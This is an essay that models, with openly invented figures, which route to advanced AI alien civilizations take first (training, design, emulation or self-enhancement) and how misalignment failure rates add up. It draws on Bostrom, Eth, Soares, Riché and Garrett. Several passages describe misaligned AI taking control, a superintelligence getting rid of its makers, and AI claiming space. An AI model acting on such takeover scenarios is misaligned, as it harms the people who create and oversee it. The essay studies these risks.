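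Assuming constant rates exaggerates the role of luck, though, because it implies that a species that has worked on emulation for ninety years is no closer to it than one that has just begun. Real technologies take several steps. Suppose training and emulation each take four steps, and an emulation step takes twice as long on average. At any moment, the next step completed has a two-thirds chance of being a training step. The first route to complete four steps wins, as in a best-of-seven series, so training comes first 83% of the time. If each route took only one step, training would come first 67% of the time.

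The formula also covers only one kind of species at a time. Suppose half of all species have the three waits we started with, and the other half breed so quickly that self-enhancement takes 10 years on average. Training comes first for 57% of the first half and 15% of the second, or 36% overall.

### What cheap computing does to the race

The waits aren't independent, although the formula assumes they are. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) worked out which technologies three kinds of machine depend on. AI that programmers build from the ground up, whether trained or designed, needs AI research. AI that borrows the brain's principles needs neuroscience. Emulation needs neuroscience and also, in Eth's view, probes small enough to measure what happens inside living synapses, because slices of a dead brain show its structure but not its activity.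 Sandberg and Bostrom thought slices and laboratory experiments on neurons might be enough. Computing hardware is the only major technology that all three kinds of machine need directly.

Suppose training and emulation both need cheap computing, which takes 40 years on average to arrive. After that, training takes another 10 years and emulation another 60, so their average waits are still 50 and 100 years. Self-enhancement doesn't need cheap computing, and its average wait is still 200 years.

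| Route | Independent waits | Shared wait of 40 years for computing | Shared wait of 400 years for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 57% | 68% | 27% |
| Emulation | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Self-enhancement | 14% | 20% | 68% |

Emulation's share falls from 29% to 11%, although its average wait hasn't changed. When the waits were independent, emulation sometimes came first because training happened to be late. But if the usual reason for late training is that computing is expensive, emulation is late too.

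Slow progress in computing helps only self-enhancement. Training stays six times as likely as emulation to come first in both of the right-hand columns. Emulation is the most likely to come first if the species has done most of the scanning and measuring before its computers are ready. If emulation needed only 5 more years after computing became cheap, instead of 60, it would come first 55% of the time in the 40-year case.

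People who design an AI need computers to test their programs and check their proofs, but the same computers make it easier to build one without designing it. *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, reports his argument that people with more hardware need less understanding to build a machine intelligence, so they are more likely to use brute force. Design therefore has its best chance in a species that understood minds before it built fast computers.

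### How one route leads to another

Progress on one route also speeds up others, though the discussion so far has treated them separately. Enhanced people, for instance, might choose careful design, or they might train systems sooner than their parents would have.

Work on emulation can also produce a brain-like learning machine. According to *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, this is why he thinks AI will probably come first even if emulation research goes quickly. In the model, some of the effort a species puts into emulation therefore raises the rate of training. Eth regards a brain-like learning machine as the worst of the three outcomes, and plots an AI's expected safety against its similarity to a human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first, because a more brain-like machine is messier and harder to give chosen values, then rises steeply near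 a full copy, which already has a person's values.

Even a species that gets emulations first will probably build other AI later, because a mind that has to keep the brain's layout has less room to improve. Bostrom counts this against emulation, since the species then goes through two dangerous transitions instead of one. But he also thinks the second might be less dangerous, because the emulations would already be numerous and fast, and a machine is easier to control when it isn't far cleverer than its controllers.

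Eth is more hopeful. A species could copy its most able and ethical people, and the copies could think quickly enough to give a learning machine far more feedback about values than ordinary people could. Eth concedes that if employers decide whom to copy, they may choose for profit instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that going straight to trained AI ends badly 50% of the time and the step to emulation ends badly 10% of the time. Emulating first is then safer if the copies can get the risk of the later step to trained AI below 44%. That isn't a demanding standard if their extra speed helps at all, but the comparison assumes that research on emulation doesn't produce the brain-like learner first.

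Training can open the other routes too. Trained systems already write software that people can read, and they trace neurons through brain scans. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. At 25 times the usual pace, the 60 years of work that emulation still needed in the example would take about two and a half years. Self-enhancement would speed up less, because children would still take just as long to grow up.

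### Does the first route settle the outcome?

Which route comes first matters if the first artificial minds take control and have the wrong goals, because the species then never gets to try a second route. Otherwise, the species may later move on to another route.

The routes differ in how likely they are to end the race. Eth points out that the first emulation would be about as clever as a person, and that none of the seven billion people alive at the time of writing had taken over the world. A machine built some other way might start far above human ability. The first enhanced children would be even less of a threat than the first emulation, since they would be few and only slightly cleverer than their parents. Coming first therefore matters more for training or design than for emulation or enhancement.

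On Earth, training has so far been only a stage, because people still decide what to build next. That could change quickly. Forethought expects rapid progress to bring a series of hard-to-reverse decisions with little time between them.

A route's failure rate therefore has to include later failures that the route leads to. If a species makes good emulations and those emulations build a misaligned machine, that counts as a failure of the emulation route.

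### Adding up the failures

Let a route's *share* be the fraction of species that take it first, and its *failure rate* be the fraction of those species that end up with misaligned AI, whether at the first stage or a later one. Then:

share of species whose AI is misaligned = the sum, over all routes, of share × failure rate

All the numbers in this table are invented. Emulation's 28% comes from a 10% chance of failure at the first step and 20% at the second.

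| Route | Share | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 50% | 32.5% |
| Design | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Emulation | 10% | 28% | 2.8% |
| Self-enhancement | 20% | 25% | 5.0% |
| All species | 100% | | 41.3% |

The total depends most on the failure rate of training. Raising that rate from 10% to 90%, roughly the range that informed people argue about, raises the total from 15% to 67%. The same change for design moves the total by only 4 points, because so few species design their AI. Raising the share of species that train their AI from 30% to 90%, with the other routes shrinking in proportion, raises the total only from 33% to 48%.

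The route affects this total only because failure rates differ between routes. If every route failed 40% of the time, 40% of species would have misaligned AI whatever mixture of routes they took. Someone who thinks alignment is equally hard for all minds can therefore ignore which route comes first.

It is also easy to use the average failure rate across all species in the formula instead of the rate among those that train their AI. Suppose half of all species are hasty and half are patient. Of the hasty species, 90% train their AI, and 60% of those fail. Of the patient species, 40% train theirs, and 20% of those fail. The average of the two failure rates is 40%, but most of the species that train are hasty, so 48% of them fail. Patience, coordination and skill probably affect both which route a species takes and how well it does, so a route can have a bad record partly because careless species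 choose it.

### Soares's guess of a third

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He calls the guess wild and says he has little argument for it. He has a general sense that the problem is "hard but not that hard". He also suspects that a fair number of species are cleverer, more coherent in their thinking, or better coordinated than humans when they reach our level of technology. A species with a hive mind, for example, wouldn't need to rush. He would be inclined to guess lower, but humans, the only evolved species we have seen reach this stage, seem set on destroying themselves.

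His third counts only species killed by their misaligned AI, while the total in the table also includes any that survive it. If he is right, at least a third of species have misaligned AI. If we assume the total is exactly a third, we can work backwards to the failure rate that training would need to produce it.

| Share of species that train first | Failure rate of training, if the other routes fail 25% of the time | Failure rate of training, if the other routes never fail |
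|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 37% |
| 65% | 38% | 51% |
| 30% | 53% | Over 100%, so impossible |

Most of these rates are much lower than the one Soares seems to expect for humans, since he thinks that building AI with anything like current methods and understanding leads to catastrophe by default. Suppose he would put that failure rate at 90% (again, an invented figure). His figure of one third would then fit two very different cases. In the first, 13% of species train their AI, all of them as badly as he expects us to, and species that take other routes fail 25% of the time. In the second, every species trains its AI, but 29% do it that badly and the rest fail 10% of the time.

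His reasons could hold whether or not other species train AI systems. A cleverer species might be able to design a mind, or it might understand the minds it trained. A better coordinated species could refuse to train anything, or it could train slowly and stop when something went wrong. So even someone who accepted his estimate would learn little from it about whether training is common.

### Whether fast civilizations count for more

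The mixture counts every species once. Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, considers a count that weights civilizations by how much of space they claim. The essay introduces a series about whether other civilizations would use the universe about as well as humanity's descendants would. If they would, and if they would settle most of our region if humanity did not, then preventing human extinction matters less, and making sure that any civilization we create has good goals matters relatively more.

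In this series, Riché argues that civilizations that start spreading early leave less for the others. If we pick a settled star at random, its owners will probably descend from the winners of a long run of races between kinds of life, planets, species, countries and companies. This appears to favour whichever route to advanced minds is quickest. By the invented waits used above, that is training for a species like ours and self-enhancement for one that breeds fast. (Riché assumes that AI is what gets civilizations to the stars, on the grounds that enhancement is too limited and emulation comes too late, but allows that the assumption about enhancement may be wrong.)

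But a head start of a century or two makes almost no difference at these distances. Soares argues that the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away. If two civilizations that far apart spread toward each other at nearly the speed of light, and one starts 150 years earlier because it took a quicker route, the border between them moves by only about 75 light-years, out of the 50 million each would otherwise cover. A planet where intelligence evolved 50 million years earlier would gain 25 million light-years. So this way of counting gives much more weight to species that evolved early, but hardly any extra weight to species that built AI quickly once they had computers. The route could still matter if it affected how fast a civilization spreads, or whether it spreads at all.

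Speed matters much more among rivals on one planet, where being two years late can mean losing everything. Suppose nine out of ten countries work separately on designing AI, each with an average wait of 1,000 years, and the tenth trains its AI, with an average wait of 50 years. Training then comes first 69% of the time. Such races, which Riché also describes, are a better reason than any race between the stars to expect the quickest route to be common.

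Misaligned AI might also claim space. Soares estimates that if humanity never built superintelligence, there would be a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually overpowered it and a 30% chance that misaligned alien-built AI did. Misaligned AI therefore accounts for three in eight of the takeovers he expects, close to the third of species he thinks it destroys. His figures suggest that a civilization's machines spread about as well whether or not their makers survive.

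### A danger common to every civilization

Some writers assume that AI is dangerous to every civilization without asking how each one builds it. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI explains why astronomers have found no signs of other civilizations. The paper assumes that other civilizations arise in our Galaxy and naturally develop AI, and later superintelligence. In its scenario, competing groups turn AI into weapons and may start a war that escalates too fast for anyone to stop. If they avoid that, a superintelligence may see its makers as a nuisance. Settling several planets would spread the risk, but it takes longer than building AI.

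Garrett concludes that a typical civilization sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for how often life and technology arise, the number of civilizations transmitting in the Galaxy at any time is about 0.01 times the average number of years they transmit. That gives one or two, so it isn't surprising that nobody has heard from them.

The mixture of routes makes this explanation harder to defend. Suppose 41% of civilizations fail and last 200 years, as in the invented table, while the others keep sending signals for a million years. The average lifetime is then about 590,000 years, and the Galaxy should contain about 5,900 of them. Even if 99% failed, there would be about 100. Garrett's explanation needs failure to be almost certain on every common route. If just 1% of species enhanced themselves first, and half of those survived for a million years, there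 would be about 50 civilizations to hear. (Survivors might of course stop using radio.)

In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei argues that a rogue AI spreading through the universe can't explain the silence, because it would be just as visible as the aliens who built it. One reader replied that an AI could destroy a civilization and never leave the planet. Garrett describes a nuclear war that kills both the makers and their machines, which would leave nothing to see. But he also thinks machines would be especially well suited to space travel, and a superintelligence that got rid of its makers would have thousands of years to set out.
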